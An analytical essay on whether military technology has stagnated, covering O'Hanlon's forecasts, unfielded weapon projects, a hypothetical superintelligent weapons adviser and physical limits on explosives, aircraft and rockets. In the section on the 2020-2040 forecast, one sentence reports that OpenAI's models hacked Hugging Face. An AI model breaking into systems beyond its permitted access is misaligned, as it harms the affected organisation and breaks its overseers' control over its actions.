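As a system gains parts, the number of pairs among them grows much faster. Six parts form 15 pairs, and 1,000 parts form almost half a million. Alach suggests that the people who plan and approve weapons may no longer be able to understand systems this complicated. He adds that some fields may be close to their "scientific limit". He means the edge of current knowledge, which new research can move, rather than a limit set by physics. His clearest case is light armour. Some vehicles of nearly 20 tonnes cannot stop a bullet from a heavy machine gun, and he doubts that anyone will soon find a material that protects twice as well at the same weight.

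It's hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Alach points out that the slowdown began in the mid-1970s, well before the Cold War ended, and that President Reagan's large increase in military spending in the early 1980s produced no burst of new technology in the field. He takes this as evidence that the threat was not the only cause. But if weapons take 10 or 20 years to develop, the results of Reagan's spending would have appeared in the 1990s and 2000s, as the F-22 did.

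### O'Hanlon's forecast for 2000 to 2020

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, studied a much wider range of military technology than Alach, who looked at three kinds of large weapon. In the 1990s many American strategists believed that a "revolution in military affairs" was imminent, and that new technology would change war as much as tanks, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons had by 1945. They often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, and argued that rockets, vehicles and other equipment were starting to improve at similar rates.

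O'Hanlon tested this claim in a book published in 2000. He divided military technology into 29 kinds, from sonar to explosives, and rated how much each would advance by 2020. He based the ratings on what physics allows, the research literature and consultations with experts, including some at the national weapons laboratories. A "moderate" advance meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, and a "high" one meant 50 to 100%. A "revolutionary" advance would let forces do important things they could not previously attempt. He expected revolutionary advances only in computer hardware and software, high advances in eight other technologies and moderate advances in the remaining 19.

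In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), O'Hanlon compared these forecasts with what had happened and gave himself an A-minus. He lowered seven of the 29 ratings, including those for chemical sensors, radio and nonlethal weapons, and raised three, those for radar, missiles and robotics.

His evidence for slow progress is strongest for engines and vehicles. Car engines of a given size had become about a third more powerful since 2000, and tank engines had improved at a similar rate. Researchers working on explosives were seeking gains of several percent. Large warships still travelled at about 30 knots, as they had a century earlier. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about as much as it had during the Apollo programme. Most tasks that were hard for the best armed forces in 2000, such as finding submarines and stopping ballistic missiles, were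 still hard.

The grade deserves some scepticism, since O'Hanlon was marking his own work on a scale that he calls subjective. After his corrections, 24 of the 29 technologies were rated moderate, so predicting moderate progress for everything would have got 24 right, compared with O'Hanlon's 19. But that prediction would have been wrong about computers, which affected nearly everything else.

O'Hanlon's two largest forecasting errors both involved computers. He expected robots to improve quickly but underestimated what small, cheap processors would do in aircraft and other machines. By 2018 the Pentagon owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, which he now thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that almost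 no major American weapon had computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for. A retired Army general told O'Hanlon that supply officers constantly lost track of cargo in the 1991 Gulf War and did much better in 2003, but that a cyberattack could return them to "the dark ages".

Both developments would have been hard to spot by rating each technology separately. Drones combined several technologies that were each improving at their own pace. The vulnerability came from how armed forces used computers, and it grew as the computers got better.

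### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* applied the same method to the following two decades and added ten categories, including AI, offensive cyber operations and quantum computing. He expected faster change than in the previous 20 years, led by computers, robotics and AI, with hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and laser weapons also contributing. He expected this partly because China and Russia could now afford to compete, which would restore some of the pressure that Alach thought had disappeared. According to a senior Pentagon official, China had carried out 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States by early 2018.

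O'Hanlon expected much less change in ships, engines and armour. He also thought submarines would keep their advantage over the sensors used to hunt them, and that decoys would continue to defeat defences against long-range missiles.

Six years into the period, the broad pattern he predicted looks right. He thought major breakthroughs in AI were likely, and AI's growing role in AI research supports that judgment. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which fits his warning about cyber vulnerability. Meanwhile, the United States fought Iran in 2026 largely with types of missiles and aircraft that it already owned or was developing when he wrote.

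Some details of O'Hanlon's forecasts have proved less accurate. He reported plans for a prototype laser that would protect fighters from missiles by 2021, but the Air Force ended that programme in 2024 without testing the laser on a fighter in flight. He may have been too cautious about rockets. He thought a 25% cut in launch costs was a realistic goal, and SpaceX now flies some of its boosters more than 20 times. He also predicted that by about 2040 many countries would be able to attack parked aircraft with groups of small drones that coordinate themselves. Ukraine hit Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones in June 2025, although people steered them remotely.

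### Stealth, guidance, computers and drones

Four technologies made large gains while speed and armour were levelling off, and they are the best evidence against the claim of stagnation.

The first stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, in the middle of the period that Alach describes as slow. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so making an aircraft's echo 10,000 times weaker cuts the range by a factor of ten, for example from 400 km to 40 km. A table of aircraft speeds and ceilings would not show this change. Designers have even given up speed for stealth. O'Hanlon notes that the new B-21 bomber will be subsonic because the shape that hides it from radar does not suit stable supersonic flight. Progress in stealth has since slowed. The F-35 is less stealthy than the older F-22 because the Pentagon wanted a cheaper aircraft.

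Precision guidance had an even larger effect. Suppose that a bomb destroys its target if it lands within a distance r, and that half of all bombs land within a distance c of the aiming point. If the misses scatter evenly around that point, the chance that at least one of n bombs destroys the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^(n × (r/c)²)

With r = 10 m and c = 100 m, a force needs 100 bombs for an even chance of success. If guidance reduces c to 10 m, it needs only one, with the same explosive and aircraft. Most of this improvement came before 2000, and O'Hanlon describes the progress since then as a matter of degree. But guidance has also spread to cheaper weapons, such as mortar rounds, and to more countries.

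Alach accepts that computing progressed quickly. The F-22's main computer had about 5,000 times as much memory as the F-15's. He objects that the armed forces were following the commercial market and lagging behind it, since an ordinary desktop computer of 2005 outperformed the F-22's processor. This is a good point about who was innovating, but the F-22 still had a better computer than the F-15.

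In 2008 Alach dismissed drones as a niche that had grown quickly for only two or three years. Ten years later O'Hanlon rated progress in robotics as revolutionary, but still described drones as a niche that had generally not displaced older weapons. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, so Alach's judgement now looks wrong.

### Whether speed, armour and range were the wrong things to measure

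Alach anticipated the objection that judging progress by fighters and tanks is like studying 20th-century transport by looking at horse-drawn carriages. His main reply was that armed forces were still buying fighters, tanks and warships, so they evidently still valued them. But in explaining the causes of stagnation, he also argued that military bureaucracies protect traditional weapons whether or not they are the best choice. If he is right about the bureaucracies, their purchases are weak evidence of what matters in war.

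Speed, armour and range also describe a weapon rather than a military capability. Fighters may stop getting faster because physics makes more speed very expensive, or because a pilot with a long-range missile gains little from it. In the second case, the force loses almost no capability when speeds level off.

Measuring capability directly would not always show more progress, because opponents improve too. Navies have better sonar than they had in 2000, but O'Hanlon thinks submarines have probably become quieter faster than sonar has become more sensitive. In 2006, a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it. Hitting a known, fixed target has become far easier since the 1960s, but finding a hidden submarine or a guerrilla in a crowd has not, so the main difficulty is now finding targets rather than hitting them.

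### What the record implies for AI

Even the best researchers could not end stagnation caused by physics. For example, water resistance rises faster than a ship's speed. O'Hanlon cites a proposed 55-knot transport ship that would need four to eight times as much power as today's large transports while carrying a quarter of the load, or 16 to 32 times as much power per tonne of cargo. An AI could refine the hull but not remove the resistance. Other technologies have some room to improve. Most internal combustion engines turn 20 to 30% of the energy in their fuel into motion, about half the theoretical maximum, so even a perfect design would only about double the distance a truck can drive on a full tank.

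Faster research could help a great deal where the obstacle is missing knowledge. Alach's light vehicles need a better armour material, and nobody has shown that one is physically impossible. If no such material exists, faster research would only establish that sooner. AI might also be well suited to handling complexity, because software can check half a million pairs of parts for conflicts, which an engineering team cannot do.

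AI could partly overcome the obstacles of high costs and slow institutions. It could reduce spending on engineers, but the price of a fighter jet also includes rare materials, skilled assembly and test flights. An AI could prepare a safety review in an hour, but a government that wants people to read and debate it would still have to wait for them.

Weak demand is different because a government can overcome it without AI. The United States built its mine-resistant trucks quickly once soldiers were dying from roadside bombs. A race for advanced AI could frighten governments into spending more and accepting more risk, and weapons would then improve faster partly because of that pressure rather than because of what AI can do. How much faster is uncertain. The P-51 shows what a frightened country could do in two years with 1940 technology, but no major power has had to develop something as complicated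 as the F-22 during a war for survival.

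## Weapons that were foreseen but never fielded

Fighters and tanks improved slowly after the 1970s, but they did enter service. Other weapons never did, although serious engineers promised them and governments paid for them. If these projects failed because nobody was clever enough to finish them, advanced AI might finish them quickly, but cleverer designers would have made less difference to projects that failed for other reasons.

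Some of these weapons never worked, and others worked in tests but weren't worth their price. Governments stopped some by treaty or political decision, and a few arrived decades late. These categories overlap, since a government is more likely to cancel a weapon that is also expensive and failing its tests. The question for each project is whether a far better designer, working with the same factories and materials, would have removed the obstacle.

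### Nuclear-powered aircraft and missiles

In 1946 the United States began work on a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have stayed in the air for days and reached any target from any base. Two years later an expert panel predicted one within 15 to 20 years for $2 billion, according to a chronology in *Giving Wings To The Atom*. The Air Force was more optimistic, and in 1952 it began building a nuclear power plant for a B-36 bomber that it hoped to fly in 1956. The Secretary of Defense cancelled the plan in 1953, according to a history by Air Force Materiel Command.

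President John F. Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, put its total cost at about $1.04 billion. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) estimated that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion and called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "very remote".

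One serious technical difficulty was protecting the crew from radiation. If a thickness h of shielding stops half the gamma rays, the fraction that gets through a thickness x is

fraction = 0.5^(x/h)

About 1.2 cm of lead halves the gamma radiation passing through it, so cutting the radiation by a factor of a million takes about 24 cm. A lead shell that thick around a reactor 1.5 m across would weigh about 26 tonnes, not counting the material needed to stop neutrons. This weight is most of the bomb load of a B-36, one of the largest bombers ever built. Designers could save weight by putting most of the shielding between the reactor and the crew, so the radiation made a nuclear-powered aircraft heavy and awkward but did not rule it out.

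By 1961 the aircraft also had a strong rival in missile submarines, which could already hide at sea for long periods. In the same message, Kennedy asked for ten more of these submarines, armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. He also cut back the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, to a few prototypes, because missiles would be cheaper and harder to destroy. The B-70 later reached its design speed, so it is a clear example of a weapon that worked but wasn't worth having.

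GAO found that management had made matters worse. The programme's aim kept changing between general research and a usable weapon, and the Defense Department once took more than two years to make a decision that the Atomic Energy Commission needed. Contractors built about $17 million worth of facilities that hardly anyone used. General Electric, which was developing one of the two competing engines, thought the programme ended mainly because the armed forces had no specific requirement for such an aircraft. A far better designer could probably have made the aircraft fly, but Polaris could still have done any job it was given.

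A nuclear-powered missile has no crew, so it doesn't need heavy shielding to protect one. In 1964 an American project called Pluto ran a reactor for such a missile at full power for about five minutes. The government cancelled the project weeks later, partly because ballistic missiles were faster and partly because the missile would have spread radioactive material under its flight path. Russia has since revived the idea with a missile called Burevestnik. In October 2025 Russia's top general claimed that one had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. If so, it flew at about the speed of an airliner, and it would take most of a day to reach a target that a ballistic missile could reach in half an hour. Its main attraction is that it could approach from a direction where the defender has no radar.

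### The X-ray laser and interceptors in space

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. He hoped it would make nuclear missiles useless. The government spent about $30 billion on it over ten years.

The most exotic SDI weapon was the X-ray laser, in which a nuclear explosion in space would power beams of X-rays meant to destroy many missiles at once. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory tested the principle in underground explosions in Nevada, and Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, gave senior officials very hopeful accounts of the results. By 1985 other scientists had shown that the measuring instruments had made the laser seem brighter than it was. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers still had to confirm many of the basic physical concepts before anyone could judge the weapon's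 usefulness. The project could not continue without nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. A better scientist would have caught the measurement error sooner, but might still have needed more explosions to learn whether a bright enough laser was possible.

SDI's other main idea was to station small interceptors in orbit that would ram missiles as they climbed. By 1990 the plan, called Brilliant Pebbles, involved about 4,600 interceptors. The next version had about 1,000, and President Bill Clinton's administration ended the project in 1993. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based defences of this kind, but it was not the only obstacle, since the United States left it in 2002 and still did not build the interceptors.

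President Donald Trump revived the idea in a January 2025 order for a national missile defence, which he now calls Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that most of that, $743 billion, would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Together, the interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once.

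The numbers are so lopsided because satellites can't hover over a launch site. An interceptor has three to five minutes to reach a missile while its engines are burning, and at any moment nearly all of the satellites are too far away. If an interceptor flies at speed v for a time t, and r is the satellites' distance from the centre of the Earth, the number needed to keep one within reach is roughly

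N ≈ 4r² / (v × t)²

With r = 6,770 km, v = 4 km/s and t = 180 seconds, N is about 350. In CBO's example, firing twice at each of ten missiles requires 20 interceptors within reach. Its 7,800 satellites come to 390 per interceptor within reach, close to the rough estimate of 350.

Doubling the interceptor's speed would cut the number of satellites to a quarter. However, with an ordinary rocket propellant (exhaust speed 3 km/s), each interceptor would need to be almost four times as heavy at launch, so the total mass in orbit would hardly change. An enemy could also build missiles that burn out faster, and halving the time available to intercept them would quadruple the number of satellites.

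A good designer has a better chance of lowering the cost. CBO assumes that each satellite costs an average of $22 million and lasts five years, because thin air at that height gradually drags it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would therefore take about 30,000. Launches account for less than 5% of the cost, so cheaper rockets would save little, but building each satellite for a tenth as much would greatly reduce the total. The Space Force general in charge of Golden Dome says his programme is pursuing savings of this kind. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he objects that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems. He may be right about the price, but CBO calculated the number of satellites from their orbits, not from older systems.

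The American interceptors are still at the prototype stage. The Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to demonstrate one by 2028 (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX, Anduril Among Companies to Win Golden Dome Contracts*, 2026). By December 2026 the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several other firms from parts of the competition. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that SpaceX had failed to complete a first stage that included tests of basic software and engines. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted in May that the final design of Golden Dome might not include space-based interceptors.

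China may be ahead in testing. In October 2026 one of its satellites fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three unnamed people quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*. Nobody has established publicly whether the projectile hit. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, reports that the satellite's path matched a missile launch from northern China on 31 October, though the link is unconfirmed. A hit would show that one interceptor can work, but China would also need many of them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation says in Tom's Hardware's *China's 'scientific' satellite reportedly tried to shoot down a ground-launched missile* that covering the whole planet would take thousands of interceptors because "the Earth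 moves".

### The Airborne Laser and the railgun

The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its nose. The Air Force ordered it in 1996, planned a fleet of seven and expected the first shot at a missile in 2002. The aircraft destroyed a ballistic missile in flight in February 2010, but the Pentagon shut the programme down less than two years later, after spending about $5 billion.

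Defense Secretary Robert Gates had explained why to Congress in 2009. A laser beam spreads and weakens with distance, so the aircraft would have had to circle inside Iran's borders to hit an Iranian missile as it climbed. Firing from a safe distance would have required a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. Gates also estimated that a useful force would take 10 to 20 aircraft at $1.5 billion each. Increasing the laser's power twentyfold on the same aircraft would have taken far more than refining the existing design. An exceptional designer might still have found a lighter and stronger laser, and researchers have improved lasers greatly since then.

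Weaker lasers have done better against closer targets. Israel's armed forces received their first Iron Beam, a ground-based laser that destroys rockets and drones a few kilometres away, in December 2025. The US Navy has shot down a drone with a 60-kilowatt laser mounted on a destroyer. In 2018, O'Hanlon expected short-range defence of ships to be among the most promising uses for lasers. He also listed drawbacks that still apply, including bad weather and the small number of targets a laser can destroy per minute.

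Lasers that blind soldiers need much less power than lasers that destroy targets, and the US Army was close to producing one in 1995. It cancelled the weapon that October, days before a United Nations conference agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Governments objected to the weapon's intended effect, so better engineering would have made no difference.

A railgun fires a shell with electricity instead of explosives. Current runs along one metal rail, across the back of the projectile and down a second rail, and the resulting magnetic force pushes the projectile forward. That force is

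F = ½ × L′ × I²

where I is the current and L′ depends on the shape of the rails. The US Navy began its main railgun programme in 2005 and aimed for 32 megajoules per shot, enough to throw a 10 kg projectile at about 2.5 km/s. With a 10-metre barrel and a typical L′ of half a microhenry per metre, this takes about 3.6 million amperes, over a hundred times the current in an average lightning strike.

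Such currents and speeds wear out the rails. The Navy wanted barrels to last about 1,000 shots, but early ones lasted only dozens. A designer could halve the current, but force depends on the square of the current, so the barrel would have to be four times as long to deliver the same energy. O'Hanlon wrote in 2018 that railguns "may soon replace traditional guns" on some large ships and extend their range to 100 miles or more. The Navy ended its railgun programme three years later, after spending about $500 million.

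Barrel wear was only part of the reason the railgun was never fielded. Missiles could reach much further than 100 miles, and engineers found that ordinary guns could fire the guided shell designed for the railgun, although more slowly. A better alloy would have solved the wear, but the railgun would still have had to compete with missiles and ordinary guns. Interest has since revived. Japan fired a railgun from a ship at a target vessel in 2025, and in December of that year Trump announced plans for a new American battleship with a 32-megajoule railgun, though both the ship and its gun are still only planned.

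### The hafnium bomb and the pure fusion weapon

Some atomic nuclei can store energy for years in an excited state called an isomer. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years, and a gram of it holds about as much energy as 300 kg of TNT. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make the isomer release its energy faster, and some officials imagined a hand grenade with the power of a large bomb.

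Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory repeated the hafnium experiment in 2001 with a far more intense X-ray source and found no effect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nevertheless spent several million dollars on the idea before criticism from scientists and Congress ended the work in the mid-2000s. Even if the effect had been real, laboratories could have made the isomer only in tiny amounts and at enormous cost. A superintelligent adviser could have saved the money by explaining why the first result was probably wrong, but it could not have changed the physics of hafnium.

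A pure fusion weapon would fuse light nuclei without the fission bomb that sets off existing hydrogen bombs. Weapons scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, partly because such a weapon would need no uranium or plutonium, the hardest materials for a new nuclear power to obtain. In 1998 the US Department of Energy declassified a statement that it had invested substantially in research on pure fusion weapons, that no credible design had resulted, and that the United States was not developing any.

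Civilian fusion research suggests how far away a pure fusion weapon is. In December 2022, a fusion experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the target. That is about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT releases. The lasers fill a building the size of three football fields and drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity supply. No published assessment proves that a pure fusion weapon is impossible, so nobody can say with confidence whether a much better designer could design one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to build the first atomic bombs, took the possibility seriously enough to urge President Clinton in 1997 not to fund research into it.

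### Hypersonic gliders

A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle to the edge of space. The vehicle then glides for thousands of kilometres through the upper atmosphere, changing course as it goes. The Austrian engineer Eugen Sänger designed an early version, a piloted bomber, for Nazi Germany. In 1957 the US Air Force started work on a piloted glider called Dyna-Soar. President Kennedy listed it in 1961 among several space projects that needed more money, but his defense secretary cancelled it in December 1963, after the Air Force had spent about $400 million without flying it.

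Russia announced in December 2019 that its Avangard glider had entered service. China had shown its shorter-range DF-17 in a parade two months earlier. In late 2025, more than 60 years after Dyna-Soar, the US Army had still not finished equipping its first hypersonic missile battery.

The delay was partly technical, because a glider spends far longer than a ballistic warhead in air hot enough to destroy it. An experimental American glider failed in both of its flights, in 2010 and 2011. Engineers learned slowly because they rarely ran tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2011 that Mark Lewis, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, had complained that the service's culture of flight testing was "intolerant of failure". By then a different hypersonic vehicle, the X-51A, had flown for 200 seconds on its first test and failed on its second.

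The larger cause was a lack of demand. For most of the Cold War, an ordinary ballistic warhead could reach its target because there were hardly any defences to stop it, so a glider would have cost more and added little. Russia's interest grew after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and began building defences. A far better designer could probably have produced a working glider decades earlier, but the superpowers would have had little reason to buy it.

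### Would a better designer have made the difference?

The table gives a judgement for each project. "Rival solution" means that another weapon could do the same job better or more cheaply.

| Project | Main obstacle | Would a far better designer have removed it? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–61 | Rival solution, materials | No. It might have flown, but missiles would still have been better | No known aircraft programme; Russia claims a long missile flight |
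| X-ray laser, late 1970s–1992 | Physics, politics | Unclear | Abandoned |
| Space-based interceptors, 1987–93 | Cost, politics | Partly, by making satellites much cheaper | US prototypes; one reported Chinese test |
| Airborne Laser, 1996–2011 | Physics, cost | Partly, with a lighter and stronger laser | Weaker lasers used at short range |
| US naval railgun, 2005–21 | Materials, rival solution | The barrel perhaps, the rivals no | Japanese tests; American plans |
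| Hafnium bomb, 1999–mid-2000s | Physics | No | Abandoned |
| Pure fusion weapon, from the 1950s | Physics | Unknown | None known to exist |
| Hypersonic gliders, from 1957 | Rival solution, materials | Yes, but few would have wanted one | In service in Russia and China |

Hypersonic gliders are the only case where we can be fairly confident that better design would have changed the outcome. It might also have fixed the railgun's barrel or made interceptors affordable. But several weapons failed in competition with other weapons. A better designer would presumably have improved missiles too, for example, so the nuclear aircraft would have remained as far behind them as before.

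### The engineers of 1960 with a superintelligent adviser

To separate the value of intelligence from the value of everything else, suppose that in 1960 the American engineers working on such weapons had a superintelligent adviser that could answer any question that reasoning and existing data could settle, but no extra factories, materials or test sites.

Hypersonic gliders would probably have succeeded. The country already had large rockets, heat-resistant materials and test ranges, and the hardest remaining problems were predicting how hot air would flow around the vehicle and working out how to steer it. The adviser could have done much of that by calculation, reducing the number of test flights needed. Pluto's missile would probably have flown as well, since its reactor worked in 1964 without such help. The nuclear-powered aircraft might have flown by the mid-1960s and then lost out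 to Polaris.

Space-based interceptors would have failed because the United States managed fewer than 20 successful orbital launches in 1960, and no factory could make electronics small and tough enough to guide an interceptor. The adviser could have written down the design of a modern computer chip, but making one requires extremely pure materials and precise machines that did not exist. An Airborne Laser would have faced similar problems with its mirrors, sensors and computers. The railgun would still have needed enormous pulses of electricity and rails that could survive them. The adviser would have advised against pursuing the hafnium bomb. Whether the X-ray laser and the pure fusion weapon would have worked depends on physics that nobody has settled publicly.

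The adviser might have been most useful in suggesting weapons that were not on anyone's list. Theodore Maiman demonstrated the first laser in May 1960, and by 1968 American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. These were ordinary bombs fitted with a light sensor and movable fins, so factories of the early 1960s could probably have made them within a few years of seeing a design. They changed war far more than a nuclear-powered bomber would have. The mathematics behind the first stealth aircraft came from a 1962 paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, and the adviser could have worked it out sooner, but stabilising such an awkwardly shaped aircraft with the electronics of the time would have been harder.

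The experiment's ban on new factories is artificial. Over ten or twenty years, the adviser could have helped people build better machine tools and use them to make chips. The country would then have reached modern electronics sooner than it did, but the pace would have depended on how quickly people could build and improve the plants.

### Predictions that came true

These examples are weak evidence because they were all chosen for having failed or arrived late. A list of successful predictions would give the opposite impression.

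H. G. Wells's atomic bomb, the example that Pimpale uses, would top a list of weapons that were foreseen and later built, although Wells got the details wrong. The bombs in his novel keep exploding for weeks instead of destroying a city in an instant, and an airman drops them by hand over the side of his plane. Wells also predicted something like the tank in a 1903 story. But in 1901 he had written that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea", and German submarines went on to sink thousands of ships in the First World War.

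Long-range missiles are an even better example of a correct prediction, because experts dismissed them. Hermann Oberth described large liquid-fuelled rockets in 1923, and Germany was firing V-2 missiles at London 21 years later. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told the Senate that an accurate nuclear missile with a range of 3,000 miles would remain impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Bush had relied on the limits of 1945 engineering, and someone who now dismisses cheap space-based interceptors could make the same mistake.

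A fairer test uses a list drawn up before the results were known. In 2018, O'Hanlon named seven technologies that might advance very fast by 2040: lasers, reusable rockets, hypersonic missiles, railguns, unmanned submarines, biological pathogens and nanomaterials. Eight years later, lasers and hypersonic missiles are in service in small numbers and reusable rockets are routine. The American railgun programme ended, though other railgun programmes continue. This record is much better than the table of failures suggests, but O'Hanlon was choosing among technologies that laboratories were already developing, which is easier than judging ideas decades ahead.

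Both kinds of list leave out weapons that few people expected. In early 1935 the British Air Ministry asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether a beam of radio waves could disable an enemy aircraft or its crew. Newspapers had been writing about such "death rays" for years. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that the power required was impractically large. But Wilkins also knew that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals, and the two men proposed using this to detect bombers. Within weeks they had detected an aircraft about 13 km away, and by 1940 a chain of radar stations was guiding British fighters to German bombers.

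## Physical limits on energy, speed and range

Calculations like the one that led Arnold Wilkins to reject the death ray can show how much explosives, missiles, aircraft and lasers could still improve under the known laws of physics, whoever designs them. The room for improvement varies enormously between technologies. The best hydrogen-burning rocket engines are within about 15% of their maximum exhaust speed, while the energy needed to make antimatter could in principle fall by a factor of billions.

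### Energy per kilogram

The table shows how much energy, in megajoules (MJ), a kilogram of each material can release.

| Source of energy | MJ per kg | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | about 0.9 | 0.2 times |
| TNT | 4.2 | 1 |
| Hydrogen plus the oxygen it burns with | 13.4 | 3 times |
| Jet fuel, burning in air | 43 | 10 times |
| Hydrogen, burning in air | 120 | 29 times |
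| Uranium-235, if every nucleus splits | about 80 million | 19 million times |
| Antimatter and matter destroying each other | 90 billion | 21 billion times |

Jet fuel has more energy per kilogram than TNT partly because its figure leaves out the mass of the oxygen that an aircraft takes from the air. Including that oxygen lowers the figure to about 10 MJ/kg. An explosive has to carry its own oxygen, and it is destructive because it releases its energy within microseconds.

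Explosives, batteries and fuels all get their energy from chemical reactions, in which atoms rearrange their outer electrons. A new chemical bond releases at most a few electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy suited to single atoms. The energy per kilogram is

MJ per kg ≈ 96 × (energy released in eV) / (mass of the atoms)

with the mass in units of roughly one hydrogen atom. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom end up as water, they release about 2.5 eV and weigh 18 units, which gives 13 MJ/kg. Fission splits the nucleus, whose particles hold together about a million times more strongly than atoms in a molecule do. One uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV from 235 units, or roughly 80 million MJ/kg. No designer can change the strength of chemical bonds, so no explosive, battery or fuel will come close to that.

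Chemical explosives could still hold more energy than they do now. The best in service hold perhaps 50% more than TNT, and chemists have calculated values of up to about 23 MJ/kg, or 5.5 times that of TNT, for molecules that nobody has made in useful amounts. But the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its energy, so an explosive with 5.5 times the energy of TNT would extend that distance by about three-quarters. For the same reason, a nuclear weapon with a thousand times the yield of an existing one would have only ten times the blast radius.

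One possible exception is metallic hydrogen, which is hydrogen compressed until it becomes a metal. Because hydrogen atoms are so light, it could release about 216 MJ/kg when it turns back into ordinary hydrogen. Physicists still dispute whether anyone has made it, and nobody has shown that it would stay metallic once the pressure was released.

Batteries have more room to improve. A lithium-ion cell delivers about 3.7 eV for each lithium ion, but the electrodes, electrolyte and casing weigh around 400 atomic mass units per ion, so the cell holds only 0.9 MJ/kg. A battery that combined lithium with oxygen could in theory hold about 12 MJ/kg, but researchers have struggled for decades to make one that survives repeated charging.

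For aircraft, energy per kilogram translates directly into range. In steady flight,

range = efficiency × (lift / drag) × (fuel energy per kg / g) × ln(starting mass / final mass)

where g is the strength of gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. Take an aircraft that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into useful work, has 18 times as much lift as drag and burns fuel equal to 40% of its starting mass. It can fly about 14,000 km. With the same weight of lithium-ion batteries it could fly about 500 km, even though an electric motor wastes much less energy.

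Better fuels would add little to these ranges. In *The Limits Of Tactical Aviation Technology*, Thomas McCabe describes an experimental American jet fuel, JP-900, that is only several percent more energy-dense than existing fuels. Hydrogen holds almost three times as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, but even as a liquid it takes up four times as much space for the same energy. Better engines and wings would add more range. Raising the efficiency in the example to 50% and the lift-to-drag ratio to 25 would double the range on the same fuel.

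Antimatter has by far the most energy per kilogram. A gram of it reacting with a gram of ordinary matter would release the energy of 43,000 tonnes of TNT, almost three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But it has no usable natural source, and making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases. The antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can release only roughly one ten-billionth of the energy used to make it. At that rate, making a gram would take all the world's electricity for about 16,000 years. A vastly more efficient factory is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build one. A state that wants a very large explosion can already get one much more cheaply from a nuclear weapon.

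### Rockets

A rocket accelerates by throwing propellant backwards. The rocket equation relates the speed it gains, v, to the speed of its exhaust, u:

starting mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

An intercontinental missile needs to reach about 7 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, typical of missile propellants, its mass at launch must be about 10.3 times its mass after the burn, so propellant makes up 90% of the launch mass. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s, the ratio is about 4.7 and the propellant share is 79%. A warhead moving at 7 km/s has 24.5 MJ of kinetic energy per kilogram, almost six times the chemical energy of TNT. But with the 3 km/s exhaust, the missile has to burn more than nine kilograms of propellant for every kilogram it brings to that speed.

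The missile's structure takes up much of the remaining mass. Suppose that the casing, tanks and engine make up a tenth of the weight of each fuelled stage. In a single-stage missile with 3 km/s exhaust, the structure would weigh slightly more than the final mass that the equation allows, leaving nothing for a warhead. With two stages, the first dropped when empty, the warhead can make up about 5.5% of the launch mass. A third stage raises this only to about 6.4%. Staging brought a large gain without better propellant, but engineers have been using it since the 1950s.

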